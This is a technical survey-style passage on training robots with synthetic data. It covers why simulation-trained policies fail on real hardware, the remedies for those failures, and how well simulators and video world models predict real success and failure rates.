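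In the simplest version of the middle round, called behavioral cloning, the model looks at each example and estimates how likely each possible action is. Training then makes the demonstrated action more likely. With real and synthetic data together, training tries to minimise

L = −(1 − w) · E_real[log π(a | o, i)] − w · E_syn[log π(a | o, i)]

Here π(a | o, i) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the instruction i. E_real and E_syn are averages over the real and synthetic examples, and w is the share of training that uses synthetic data. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-1 by minimising the same kind of average, without separating real and synthetic examples. The formula has no term for whether an example is physically possible, so the policy imitates an impossible grasp as closely as a possible one.

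The mixing weight w can matter as much as the data itself. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, combined 88 hours of real teleoperation with 780,000 synthetic trajectories from simulation and video models, according to *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. If each trajectory lasted 30 seconds, the synthetic data would total 6,500 hours, and a model that trained on every hour equally would spend about 1% of its training on the real recordings. Developers therefore usually give real data more weight than its share of the dataset.

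Nobody has a reliable rule for how much data to use from each source. He and Xu describe ReMix, a method that learned how to weight the parts of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million real trajectories from 22 types of robot. On the same data, the learned weights beat equal weights by over 40% and weights chosen by experts by over 20%. According to He and Xu, mixing can also backfire when the sources are narrow and look very different from each other, because a policy can learn to recognise which source an image came from instead of learning the task. Simulated and real images can differ in this way, so a policy could learn one behavior for each.

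### Success with and without synthetic data

To test synthetic data fairly, researchers would train a model on real demonstrations alone, train the same model again on those demonstrations plus the synthetic data, and run both versions many times on the same real robot. Published results only partly meet this standard.

RoVi-Aug (2025) uses an image generator to repaint real demonstrations so that they seem to show a different robot or camera angle. He and Xu report that this raised success across several robots by up to 30%, and that the policy also worked on a combination of robot and camera that was missing from the original recordings. The 30% figure is the best case, and they don't give the number of trials.

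SplatSim (2025) replaced real training data instead of adding to it. It rebuilt real scenes in a simulator with near-photographic images, trained policies there, and ran them on a real robot without further training. The policies succeeded 86.25% of the time on average, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data. That is impressive for policies trained only in simulation, but they failed five and a half times as often. He and Xu again give only the averages, not the number of trials, which matters because with 20 attempts per policy, a difference of 16 successes to 12 could easily be chance.

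An earlier result from Brohan and colleagues is consistent with RoVi-Aug's. They found that adding simulated data to RT-1's real demonstrations helped the model handle new situations without making it worse at its original tasks.

Outside groups have done little to check any of this. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on reusing robot data, models and skills. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated what was supposed to help, but only 15 also reported the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. They found no comparison that an independent group had repeated. NVIDIA researchers helped develop both MimicGen and DreamGen, so repeats by groups with no stake in the results would be especially useful.

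Synthetic data also competes with real data. Generalist says that it trained GEN-1 on recordings of people, with no large simulation dataset, and then needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It reports average success of 99% on a set of tasks that include folding boxes and packing phones. Its previous model provides a more informative comparison, averaging 64% with this kind of pretraining and 19% without it. These are the company's own figures for tasks it selected, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried. Still, they suggest that a robot can learn such tasks without synthetic demonstrations. NVIDIA's own million hours of human recordings suggest that it doesn't expect simulation alone to be enough.

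Robots trained on good real data can still be unreliable. After further training on their 15,952 hours of teleoperation, Takanami and colleagues' policies succeeded in 60 of 70 trials on a real Toyota robot. Each trial covered a single step, such as grasping a bottle. If each step in a five-step job independently had the same 86% chance of success, the whole job would succeed slightly less than half the time.

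### What the filters miss

Developers filter each kind of data differently. For real recordings, software checks for broken sensor streams and unusual durations, and people inspect a sample. In MimicGen, the simulator checks whether the task succeeded. Generated video is harder to filter because it has no underlying scene to check. Developers can use a vision-language model to assess whether the video follows the instruction and looks physically plausible, or they can replay the actions inferred from the video in a simulator.

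A vision-language model may catch a box that vanishes or passes through a shelf, but it is much less likely to notice a gap of a few millimetres between finger and box, and it can't measure force. Replaying the actions in a simulator helps detect the gap but introduces the simulator's own contact errors. He and Xu warn that a video can look right and still show the wrong consequences of an action. They add that training and evaluation may share the same error if the world model's predictions are never tested physically.

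Filters also can't add situations that nobody generated. *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes filling in dangerous and rare situations as the main job of simulated data. Simulation suits that job well because nobody has to stand in front of a real forklift, but someone has to think of each situation first. Liu and David mention a project that generated images of fire hydrants and crosswalks for a street-scene detector because its developers already knew that real examples were scarce. A warehouse team might think of a worker who steps out from behind a rack, but not of one lying under a conveyor to free a jammed box. Language models can suggest more scenes, though they may well overlook the same ones.

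Filtering for success makes this worse. All of RT-1's training demonstrations were successful, MimicGen discards its failures, and only 0.06% of the episodes that Takanami and colleagues trained on are labeled as failures. A policy trained this way gets few examples of what to do after a box slips, unless developers deliberately record or generate recoveries.

People are rare in the data too. Before releasing their recordings, Takanami and colleagues ran a person detector on every video to protect bystanders' privacy, and it flagged 8.6% of the videos. The bystanders happened to be there while the robot was doing something else. A policy that imitates such recordings learns how to stock the shelf, but the recordings may contain no example of a robot stopping because someone reached for the same bottle.

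## Why do skills learned in simulation fail on real robots, and what reduces the failures?

Training in a simulator fits a policy to that simulator's floors, motors and cameras, which always differ from real ones. Some differences are harmless, but others make a robot drop parts or stop too late. Engineers can't remove them all, so they have to work out which ones matter for a particular robot and job.

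### The reality gap and the performance gap

The reality gap is a difference between two environments, whereas the performance gap is a difference between two results of the same policy. Aljalbout and colleagues define both. In slightly simplified notation, the reality gap has two main parts, one for physics and one for sensing:

G_dyn = E_real [ D( T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E_real [ D( O_sim(s), O_real(s) ) ]

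- T_sim(s, a) and T_real(s, a) are the states that can follow action a in state s, with their probabilities, in the simulator and in reality.
- O_sim(s) and O_real(s) are the sensor readings that state s can produce in each.
- D is a measure of how much the two differ, and is zero if they are identical.
- E_real is the average over situations that the real robot gets into.

The performance gap uses J, the expected total reward that training tries to maximise:

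G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The performance gap can be small even if the reality gap is large. Suppose a warehouse floor has 30% less friction than its digital twin. The simulated physics is wrong at every step, but a cart that accelerates and turns gently doesn't need the extra friction, so it delivers its loads on time in both places. A small reality gap can also cause a large performance gap. In Noseworthy and colleagues' assembly task, the peg had only half a millimetre of clearance, so an error of that size in the socket's width could remove all of it. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to shrink the performance gap, and that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary.

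A policy with a small performance gap can still perform badly. If it fails every time in both simulation and the real world, its gap is zero. The formula also covers only what the reward measures. If the reward counts only delivered boxes, a robot could have no performance gap and still pass much closer to people than it did in the simulator.

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, researchers have to run the same policy in both under matching conditions. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives a figure only for an indoor circuit, where the conditions matched. One lap took 6.1 seconds in simulation and 6.85 seconds on the real bicycle, an 11% lower average speed. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies in a digital twin and on a real robot arm whose parts cost about $150. All five succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

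Reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that perform better in simulation than on real robots, because they learn to avoid simulator errors that make the task harder and exploit those that make it easier. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions navigation policies that learned to take shortcuts through space a real robot couldn't enter.

*Physical AI* (2026) explains that small errors also grow, because an early mistake puts the robot in a state its training didn't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. The same survey adds that the simulator's test for success can be wrong. For example, it might count a part as inserted because the part reached the right depth, even though it would fall out of a real fixture.

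### A cart that stops too late

Stopping distance shows how a few ordinary errors add up. A cart travelling at speed v covers v × t metres in the t seconds before the brakes act, then v² / (2a) metres while decelerating at a. The figures below, for a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second, are made up but plausible.

| | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 50 ms | 150 ms |
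| Distance covered during the delay | 0.075 m | 0.225 m |
| Deceleration | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Distance covered while braking | 0.375 m | 0.563 m |
| Total stopping distance | 0.45 m | 0.79 m |

The real cart needs 75% more room to stop. If its policy has learned to brake when someone is standing 65 centimetres ahead, the simulated cart stops 20 centimetres short of the person, but the real cart would hit them at about 0.74 metres per second, half its original speed.

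The cart's delivery record might not show this problem before the cart hits someone. If the cart has to brake hard for a person once in several thousand trips, its success rate will be almost the same in simulation and in reality.

### Where the differences come from

**Contact and friction.** Real materials deform under pressure, their friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. Physics engines simplify all this. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the typical symptom is an object slipping out of a grip that held it in simulation. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that simplified contact can produce movements that look plausible but don't match real physics, so watching the simulation may not reveal the problem.

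Soft objects are harder still, which matters for warehouses that handle bags and clothing. A 2018 project described by He and Xu trained a robot arm on simulated cloth and then tested it on real cloth. The arm succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging.

Most simulators model a motor as delivering exactly the requested torque immediately. Real motors respond with a lag and often don't respond at all to very small commands, and their gears have some play between the teeth. Manufacturers also add filters and current limits in firmware that customers usually can't inspect, so developers may not know what happens to a command after it leaves the policy. These differences can make the robot's movements jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed.

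Communication is almost perfect in a simulator, but messages on a real robot can arrive late or get lost. Many robots slow gradually to a stop when communication is lost for long, and a policy trained without such interruptions has never had to recover from one. Aljalbout and colleagues make the same point about safety mechanisms such as virtual walls, which developers commonly add to the real robot but not to the simulated one. These mechanisms can therefore widen the reality gap unless developers simulate them too.

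The torque a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Simulators rarely model these voltage changes, so a mobile robot near the end of its charge may be too weak to make a sudden movement that worked every time in training.

**Wear and heat.** Joints loosen, wheels wear smooth and motors behave differently when hot, so a robot that matched its simulator when tested may no longer match it months later. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed robots should keep learning, criticizes the usual remedies for assuming that developers can close the gap between simulation and reality during training.

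**Sensors and lighting.** Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion from fast movement. Simulated depth images lack the gaps that real ones have at the edges of objects, and simulated lidar may ignore how a surface's material and angle affect the strength of the return. Simulators also tend to add noise that has a fixed size and changes randomly with every frame, whereas real noise depends on distance, light and motion, and persists across frames. A policy can average out random noise, but not a reflection from a shrink-wrapped pallet, which may stay in view as long as the robot faces it.

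### Simulated people

People are arguably the hardest part of a factory to simulate. The simplest simulated workers follow scripts. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration File Guide*, a person in its current simulator can wander, patrol a set path or stand still. The software chooses between these at random, using weights the developer sets. With the default settings, everyone wanders at 1 metre per second for 5 to 15 metres, then stands idle for 2 to 5 seconds.

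Unless developers use an experimental alternative, the simulated workers react only to triggers set up in advance. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a worker who walks into a loading zone pauses for a few seconds. Developers can vary the workers' speeds and write more triggers, but the workers still behave as the developers expect workers to behave. In its documentation for *Actor Control*, an older version of the software, NVIDIA warned that the characters' avoidance of moving obstacles was "best effort and not guaranteed", and that they might walk into one another.

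NVIDIA also supplies a test scene for Halos, its safety system for autonomous machines. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Configuration* describes a warehouse with three workers and a forklift. One worker repeatedly inspects things, another bends to gather things and the third picks things up, while the forklift follows a programmed route. A run lasts 20 seconds by default. Every run starts from the same random seed, which makes the scene useful for checking whether a software update has broken something, but it covers very little of what workers do around forklifts.

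Research on robots that move through crowds mostly controls the simulated people with rules instead of scripts. *Ratatouille* (2025) reports that many simulators use a rule called ORCA, under which each simulated person picks a velocity that avoids collisions, on the assumption that everyone else will do a share of the avoiding. If simulated people always make room for the robot, its policy can learn not to make room for them.

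*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) deals with this by making the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so the policy must learn to avoid them without relying on them to move aside. The simulated people can see the robot only in the tests. As a result, the policy gets no practice during training with people who respond to a robot, such as someone who freezes in front of it or jumps back into its path.

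Adding random noise to the rules that control simulated people doesn't make them move realistically. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) tested policies with noisy ORCA pedestrians and acknowledged that real people don't deviate in that way. A worker who turns round to fetch a dropped scanner makes one large, deliberate change of direction, whereas the noise produces many small random ones.

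Robots trained with simulated people can fail when real people behave differently. *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) tested a policy trained with simulated people on a small wheeled robot in a university building. The robot avoided people whether they reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when people deliberately blocked its path, because nobody in the simulation had done that. The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the simulated people.

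Robots can also misinterpret a pedestrian's pause. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a navigation benchmark, examined what robots do when a simulated pedestrian briefly stops walking. Human operators steering the robot waited correctly in 81.8% of these cases and intruded on the pedestrian in 15.9%. Existing navigation models had much more difficulty interpreting the pauses.

The latest work bases simulated pedestrians on recordings instead of rules. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) takes its pedestrians from videos that people filmed while walking through streets. The resulting policy succeeded in 92.6% of episodes from 19 videos it hadn't trained on. The original camera's path passed the same collision test in only 72% of episodes. The people filming presumably didn't bump into someone that often, so the simulator's collisions must differ from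 real ones. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) combines movement learned from data with physically simulated bodies, and its policy ran on a real robot in a school corridor without further training.

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out that people move differently when a robot is present, and that the change depends on the robot's body and behavior. Recordings of pedestrians on a street without robots don't show this effect, and recordings of people around a small cart may not apply to a forklift. Most of this research also concerns people who are walking somewhere, but a factory robot has to deal with people who kneel beside a conveyor or reach past its gripper for a part.

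A test in simulation may miss these errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) notes that simulated pedestrians influence both the training of a policy and its evaluation. If the pedestrians in both give way more readily than real people would, a robot that relies on people to move out of its way can pass the test.

### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization is the best-known remedy. Developers train one policy in many versions of the simulator, drawing the friction, weights, delays, lighting or camera position at random from ranges they have set. Training then maximises the average score over all the versions:

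J_DR(π) = E_ξ [ J_ξ(π) ]

Here ξ is one random draw of the settings, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's score in the simulator with those settings. If real conditions resemble settings within the ranges, the policy should be able to handle them.

According to He and Xu, the early successes of training in randomized simulations came between 2017 and 2019. A policy trained in randomized indoor scenes flew a real quadrotor, and another pushed objects with a real arm after training with varied mass, friction and delay. OpenAI then trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using software that automatically widened the ranges of simulated conditions as the policy improved.

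In 2018, researchers working on a four-legged robot found that randomizing the simulated physics wasn't enough for skills to transfer to the real robot. They first had to improve the simulated motors, then randomize only what remained uncertain. *KlaskTron* (2026), which pits physical robots against each other on a tabletop, also found that policies trained with randomization around idealized motors failed on the real machine, while policies trained with an accurate motor model and no randomization worked.

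Randomizing some settings also helps more than randomizing others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied five factors while training vision-language-action models, then tested the models on a real robot. Varying camera position and table height improved success more than varying the background, lighting or clutter on the table, and varying all five together worked best. Changing the background in every frame instead of once per episode added up to about 13% to real-world success.

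The ranges can be too wide or too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The robot's forward speed was off by 0.20 metres per second with carefully chosen ranges, by 0.27 with wider ranges, because the policy became too cautious, and by 0.35 with narrower ones.

*GzDRL* (2026) found a similar trade-off for a simulated quadrotor balancing a pendulum. The policy trained with randomization scored slightly lower during training than the one trained without it (398 against 428), but higher on 1,000 test episodes with varied weights and motor response times (643 against 440). This shows that the policy tolerates variations of up to 10% in either direction in simulation, but not that it works on a real quadrotor.

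Suppose the cart's developers vary the simulated delay between 40 and 100 milliseconds and the deceleration between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s². The longest stopping distance in training is then 0.60 metres, but the real cart needs 0.79 metres, so the policy never trains on a stop that long. Wider ranges would cover the real cart, but the policy would then tend to brake earlier for everyone, and deliveries would take longer.

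The average in the formula is another weakness because, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, a rare collision barely changes it. Some methods instead train on the worst share of simulated outcomes. He and Xu consider the extra caution worthwhile when failure has serious consequences and the real conditions are unknown, which describes a robot working near people fairly well. This training still protects only against conditions included in the simulator.

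*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) reports that all known mathematical bounds on the sim-to-real gap that remains after domain randomization assume, at a minimum, a finite set of possible actions. Most robot controllers can command any speed or torque within a continuous range, so these bounds don't apply to them.

### Correcting the simulator

Developers can also make the simulator more accurate. To find out how far off it is, they record the real robot, feed the same commands to the simulated one, and compare the two movements. Aljalbout and colleagues give this as the offline replay error:

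E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real) ‖²

The error is the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over T time steps. *Physical AI* recommends this kind of replay for diagnosing errors in the physics, because different gaps need different remedies. For example, more varied lighting won't help a robot whose motors respond slowly.

System identification adjusts the simulator's settings until movements replayed in simulation match those recorded on the real robot. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fitted 60 settings for a real Booster K1 humanoid, including the friction in 22 joints and the lag of its motors, using only the robot's own sensors. After fitting, the simulator predicted new movements better than before. The researchers left out the robot's mass and balance because they couldn't estimate them well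 from these sensors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fits motor models using only joint-angle sensors, so it needs no torque sensors.

If the simulator matches the robot closely enough, a policy may not need randomization. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes a drone whose developers modelled its flight so carefully that a policy trained without randomization succeeded 90% of the time in the real world. Díez and Aznar warn that this approach is brittle because the physical robot changes over time.

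System identification can adjust only the numbers in the simulator's equations. If the equations leave something out, such as play in the gears, no setting will reproduce it. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations for the four-legged robot ANYmal with a neural network trained on recordings of the real motors. Policies trained in this hybrid simulator worked on the real robot immediately and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

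KlaskTron's motor model works in the same way. The researchers recorded 12.5 minutes of movement at 50 samples a second, or 37,500 samples, and trained a small network to predict the machine's next velocity from the last ten commands and velocities. Those ten steps cover a fifth of a second, so the network also learned the machine's delay without anyone having to measure it.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) finds that learned motor models have been slow to spread beyond four-legged robots. Its examples of other uses include a hydraulic excavator and a tendon-driven robot finger.

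A related method leaves the simulator unchanged and learns a correction to the actions sent to it. ASAP, a 2025 project on the Unitree G1 humanoid, ran policies on the real robot and recorded where its movements differed from the simulated ones. A network then learned what to add to each action so that the simulated robot would move like the real one. ASAP trained the policies further in simulation with this correction and used them for agile whole-body movements.

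A learned correction may be wrong in conditions that its recordings don't cover. KlaskTron's model learned from speeds of up to 0.7 metres per second, so it is not guaranteed to be right at 1.5. A factory robot's recordings may well lack emergencies, since the robot rarely brakes as hard as it can in normal operation.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that a simulator can be too accurate, because including all of a real robot's constraints can stop a policy from exploring enough to find good movements and can tie a project to one simulator. They propose starting in a simulator constrained only by the geometry of the robot's joints and limbs, then moving to a realistic one later. Their case study covers only one robot, Apollo, the humanoid that GXO has agreed to deploy if trials succeed, so the argument needs more tests.

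Earlier work on navigation supports the same conclusion. According to Díez and Aznar, Truong and colleagues trained a policy in a fast, crude simulator to choose only the robot's speed and direction, and left control of the motors to the robot's existing controller. Because the policy never controlled the motors, it couldn't exploit errors in how they were simulated.

### Adapting during operation

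A robot can estimate what kind of floor it is on instead of preparing for every floor in advance. Rapid motor adaptation, introduced in 2021, trains a robot to do this in two stages. First, in simulation, one network compresses the true friction, load and similar properties into a short code, and the policy learns to walk using that code as an extra input. Then a second network learns to estimate the code from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, where the true friction is unknown, the policy uses the second network's estimate.

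He and Xu report that a real four-legged robot adapted in this way within a fraction of a second. The policy that controlled Digit as it walked outdoors also uses a history of observations and actions to adjust to disturbances, without any change to its trained weights.

According to *TAM* (2026), methods that infer a simulator's settings from recent experience let one trained model adapt only to the conditions its training covered. A policy trained on dry and wet floors may handle a damp one, but hydraulic oil could be outside its training.

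The robot also has to detect the difference before it can respond. A cart that has driven gently all morning has little data on how its wheels grip under hard braking. If someone steps out just as the cart reaches an oily patch, a detection delay of a fraction of a second at 1.5 metres per second can use up much of the distance between it and the person.

### Rebuilding real scenes

Another approach is to copy the actual workplace into the simulator. RialTo, from 2024, does this in four steps:

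1. Developers scan the real scene and turn it into a digital twin with working parts, such as drawers that open.
2. They bring in a few demonstrations from the real robot.
3. The policy practises in the twin by reinforcement learning, with objects in different places and with disturbances.
4. They transfer the improved behavior back to a policy that runs on the real robot's sensors.

He and Xu report that this improved robustness across eight tasks by more than 67 percentage points over a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. The size of the gain probably reflects how fragile imitation is with few demonstrations, as well as how good the digital twin is.

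SplatSim mainly rebuilds the appearance of a scene, and its policies fell short of those trained on real data. It represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of color, fitted to photographs, and uses them to draw what the robot's camera would capture. He and Xu caution that better images don't remove errors in simulated contact, so a digital twin can look exactly like the packing station and still have the wrong friction.

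Developers still have to supply much of what a camera can't capture. Aljalbout and colleagues find that models that infer from video how objects hinge and slide are a reasonable starting point but still fall well short of reality. A scan also goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a rack.

Adding some real images to the training data can further narrow the gap in appearance between simulation and reality. Díez and Aznar trained on 45,225 simulated images combined with 4,556 real ones and reached almost 91% accuracy in classifying real images for navigation, well above the accuracy from training on either kind alone.

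### Choosing easier conditions

Developers can also design the robot and its job so that the gap between simulation and reality matters less. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend depth images over color ones, because simulators reproduce shape better than appearance, and motors with short delays and consistent torque. They also recommend running identical control software in the simulator and on the robot, since a missing filter or a different update rate can disrupt a policy.

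The simplest measure is to slow the robot down. At 0.75 metres per second, the cart would stop in 0.13 metres in simulation and 0.25 metres in reality. The simulator still has the same errors in the delay and the brakes, but the error in stopping distance falls from 34 centimetres to 12. Rudin and colleagues capped their real robot's speed for a similar reason. The bicycle's developers also gave up some speed for robustness, and describe the reality gap at higher speeds as unsolved. However, a slower robot does less work in an hour, which creates commercial pressure to raise the limit again.

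### How strong is the evidence for the remedies?

Most of these results come from the groups that invented the methods. In their November 2026 survey, He and Xu graded the central claims of 185 papers from E0, for a demonstration without a comparison, to E4. A claim reached E3 if the compared versions differed only in what the method transferred, with equal resources and the same test. For E4, the paper also had to report the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied, such as a confidence interval.

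| | All claims | Simulation to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 185 | 43 |
| Isolated what the method transferred (E3 or E4) | 145 (78.4%) | 34 (79.1%) |
| Also reported the variation (E4) | 15 (8.1%) | 3 (7.0%) |
| Independently replicated | 0 | 0 |

Without a measure of the variation, readers can't judge whether chance could explain a result. To count a result as replicated, He and Xu required a group with no author in common with the original paper to repeat the specific comparison under closely similar conditions, so success on a different robot didn't count. By that definition, the KlaskTron results with randomization support the 2018 finding on the four-legged robot but don't replicate it.

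The percentages don't describe robotics research as a whole, because He and Xu chose papers for their relevance rather than at random. One person did most of the grading, and the set includes no papers after July 2026. They graded the strongest evidence for each claim and chose the lower grade when the reporting was unclear. A paper that doesn't report the variation may still be based on enough trials, and a replication may exist outside their collection.

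The grades measure the quality of a paper's comparison, not the size or usefulness of the effect. He and Xu note that an E3 result on a real robot can be more informative to a buyer than an E4 result in simulation. They also say that randomization, better simulators and adaptation work well together, but that measuring each one's contribution requires experiments that change one at a time. A manufacturer that uses all three may have a working robot but not know which of them it depends on.

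## Can simulation show how often a robot will fail?

Developers also use simulators to test policies, including policies that learned from real data. Simulated tests can often show which of several policies works best, but they are much less reliable for predicting how often a policy will fail on a real robot. Developers usually have too little real data on failures that could injure someone even to check those predictions.

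### Ranking policies and measuring failure

A developer choosing between two policies only needs the simulator to put them in the right order. A factory manager deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know its failure rate. Most research checks simulators for the first purpose, using the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results:

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

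Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over the policies. r is 1 if the results lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The correlation coefficient r stays the same if every simulated score is too high by the same amount, or if the differences between simulated scores all shrink in proportion, because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread. Suppose three policies fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real attempts but only 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but the simulated failure rates are a tenth of the real ones.

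### From SIMPLER to scanned rooms

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real data. Li, Hsu and colleagues put photographs of the real room behind the simulated robot and matched the colors of the robot and the objects to real ones. They tested six policies on picking up a can, moving objects next to each other, and opening and closing drawers. The policies' success rates in simulation and in the real world had an average correlation of 0.924. The whole project, including a second type of robot, took about 1,500 episodes.

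The simulator also showed that one policy's success depended heavily on the color of the robot arm, a weakness nobody had tested for. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, that policy's performance dropped more than another policy's.

Li and colleagues wanted to predict relative performance and didn't expect an exact match with reality. Three of their six policies were the same model saved at different stages of training, the first right at the start. A barely trained policy is easy to tell from a finished one, which helps produce a high correlation. They warn that the correlation, r, can change a lot with small differences when the policies are about equally good, so they added a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below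 it, then averages these differences across all the policies. Swapping policies with real success rates of 80% and 75% counts as 0.05, while swapping policies with rates of 80% and 30% counts as 0.5.

SIMPLER's results matched real ones much less closely with newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated results with 1,115 real runs for five recent vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.40, while two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, averaged 0.73 and 0.79. VLA-Arena's correlation ranged from 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions to 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. A good correlation for one generation of policies, or for one kind of change in the workplace, may therefore not hold for another.

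*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test scenes from real rooms. Someone films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D scene that runs on NVIDIA's physics engine. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The researchers tested four vision-language-action models in six real scenes and their simulated copies, running each model 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in each copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. On LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-built scenes, nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95%, although some worked well on the real robot and others poorly.

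With only four models, unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.81 about one time in ten, so one scene proves little. Agreement across six is more convincing. The models also needed a short round of extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without it, small differences in lighting and shadow spoiled the ranking. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS doesn't fully replace real tests, partly because soft objects and complex contact are still hard to simulate.

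The real-world results in such comparisons are imprecise too. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 real runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

### A ranking from real robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger reference based entirely on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and picked the better one. A statistical model combined 612 of these comparisons into a ranking, allowing for differences in task difficulty.

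Evaluators who choose their own tasks cover far more situations than a fixed test does, but the scores then depend on what people in university labs thought to try. So a policy ranked at the top of RoboArena could still fail too often on a packing line.

Few success rates for industrial tasks are public, and most come from the developers, such as IndustReal's 83% to 99% for assembling parts and Generalist's average of 99% for GEN-1 on selected tasks. At 99%, a robot handling 275 bins a day, about the rate of the Digits in Georgia, would fail nearly three times a day. GXO's total of 100,000 bins can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of attempts. The published success rates also don't separate dangerous failures from those that are usually harmless, such as dropping a bin when nobody is near it.

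### Testing policies in generated video

A world model can replace the physics engine in a test by generating the camera images that the policy responds to. Google DeepMind's robotics team tried this with Veo, the company's video generator, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

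The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted well which changes would reduce success. For the best policy, an unfamiliar object reduced success the most, followed by a new background, and stray toys on the table reduced it the least. Across these changes, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86. However, each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

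Newer video models have reached higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard across eight policies, using 100 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. The second test was easier because the model got the policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so mistakes in the generated images couldn't affect what the policy did next.

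*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies fail inside seven world models with how they fail in a reference, usually a conventional simulator. The best world model's success rates for five policies had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference rates, compared with 0.942 when the researchers reran the reference simulator. The causes of failure were often wrong too. In one task, a policy failed to grasp a small block in 66% of the reference runs but in only 6% of the runs in one world model, where most failures came later, when the robot was placing the block.

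The world models were worst at predicting where a policy stops working. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the world models' predictions understated the size of the change. An engineer who relied on them could easily conclude that a robot tolerates changes that would make it fail.

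The success rates are hard to correct because they aren't always wrong in the same direction. Veo's were too low, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores slightly higher than in reality, and *WorldComposer* (2026), which uses generated 3D scenes, reports rates close to the real ones on three tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model that showed robots completing tasks after they had missed the object. A line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator. An error of seven points may be acceptable for choosing between policies, but it is far too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

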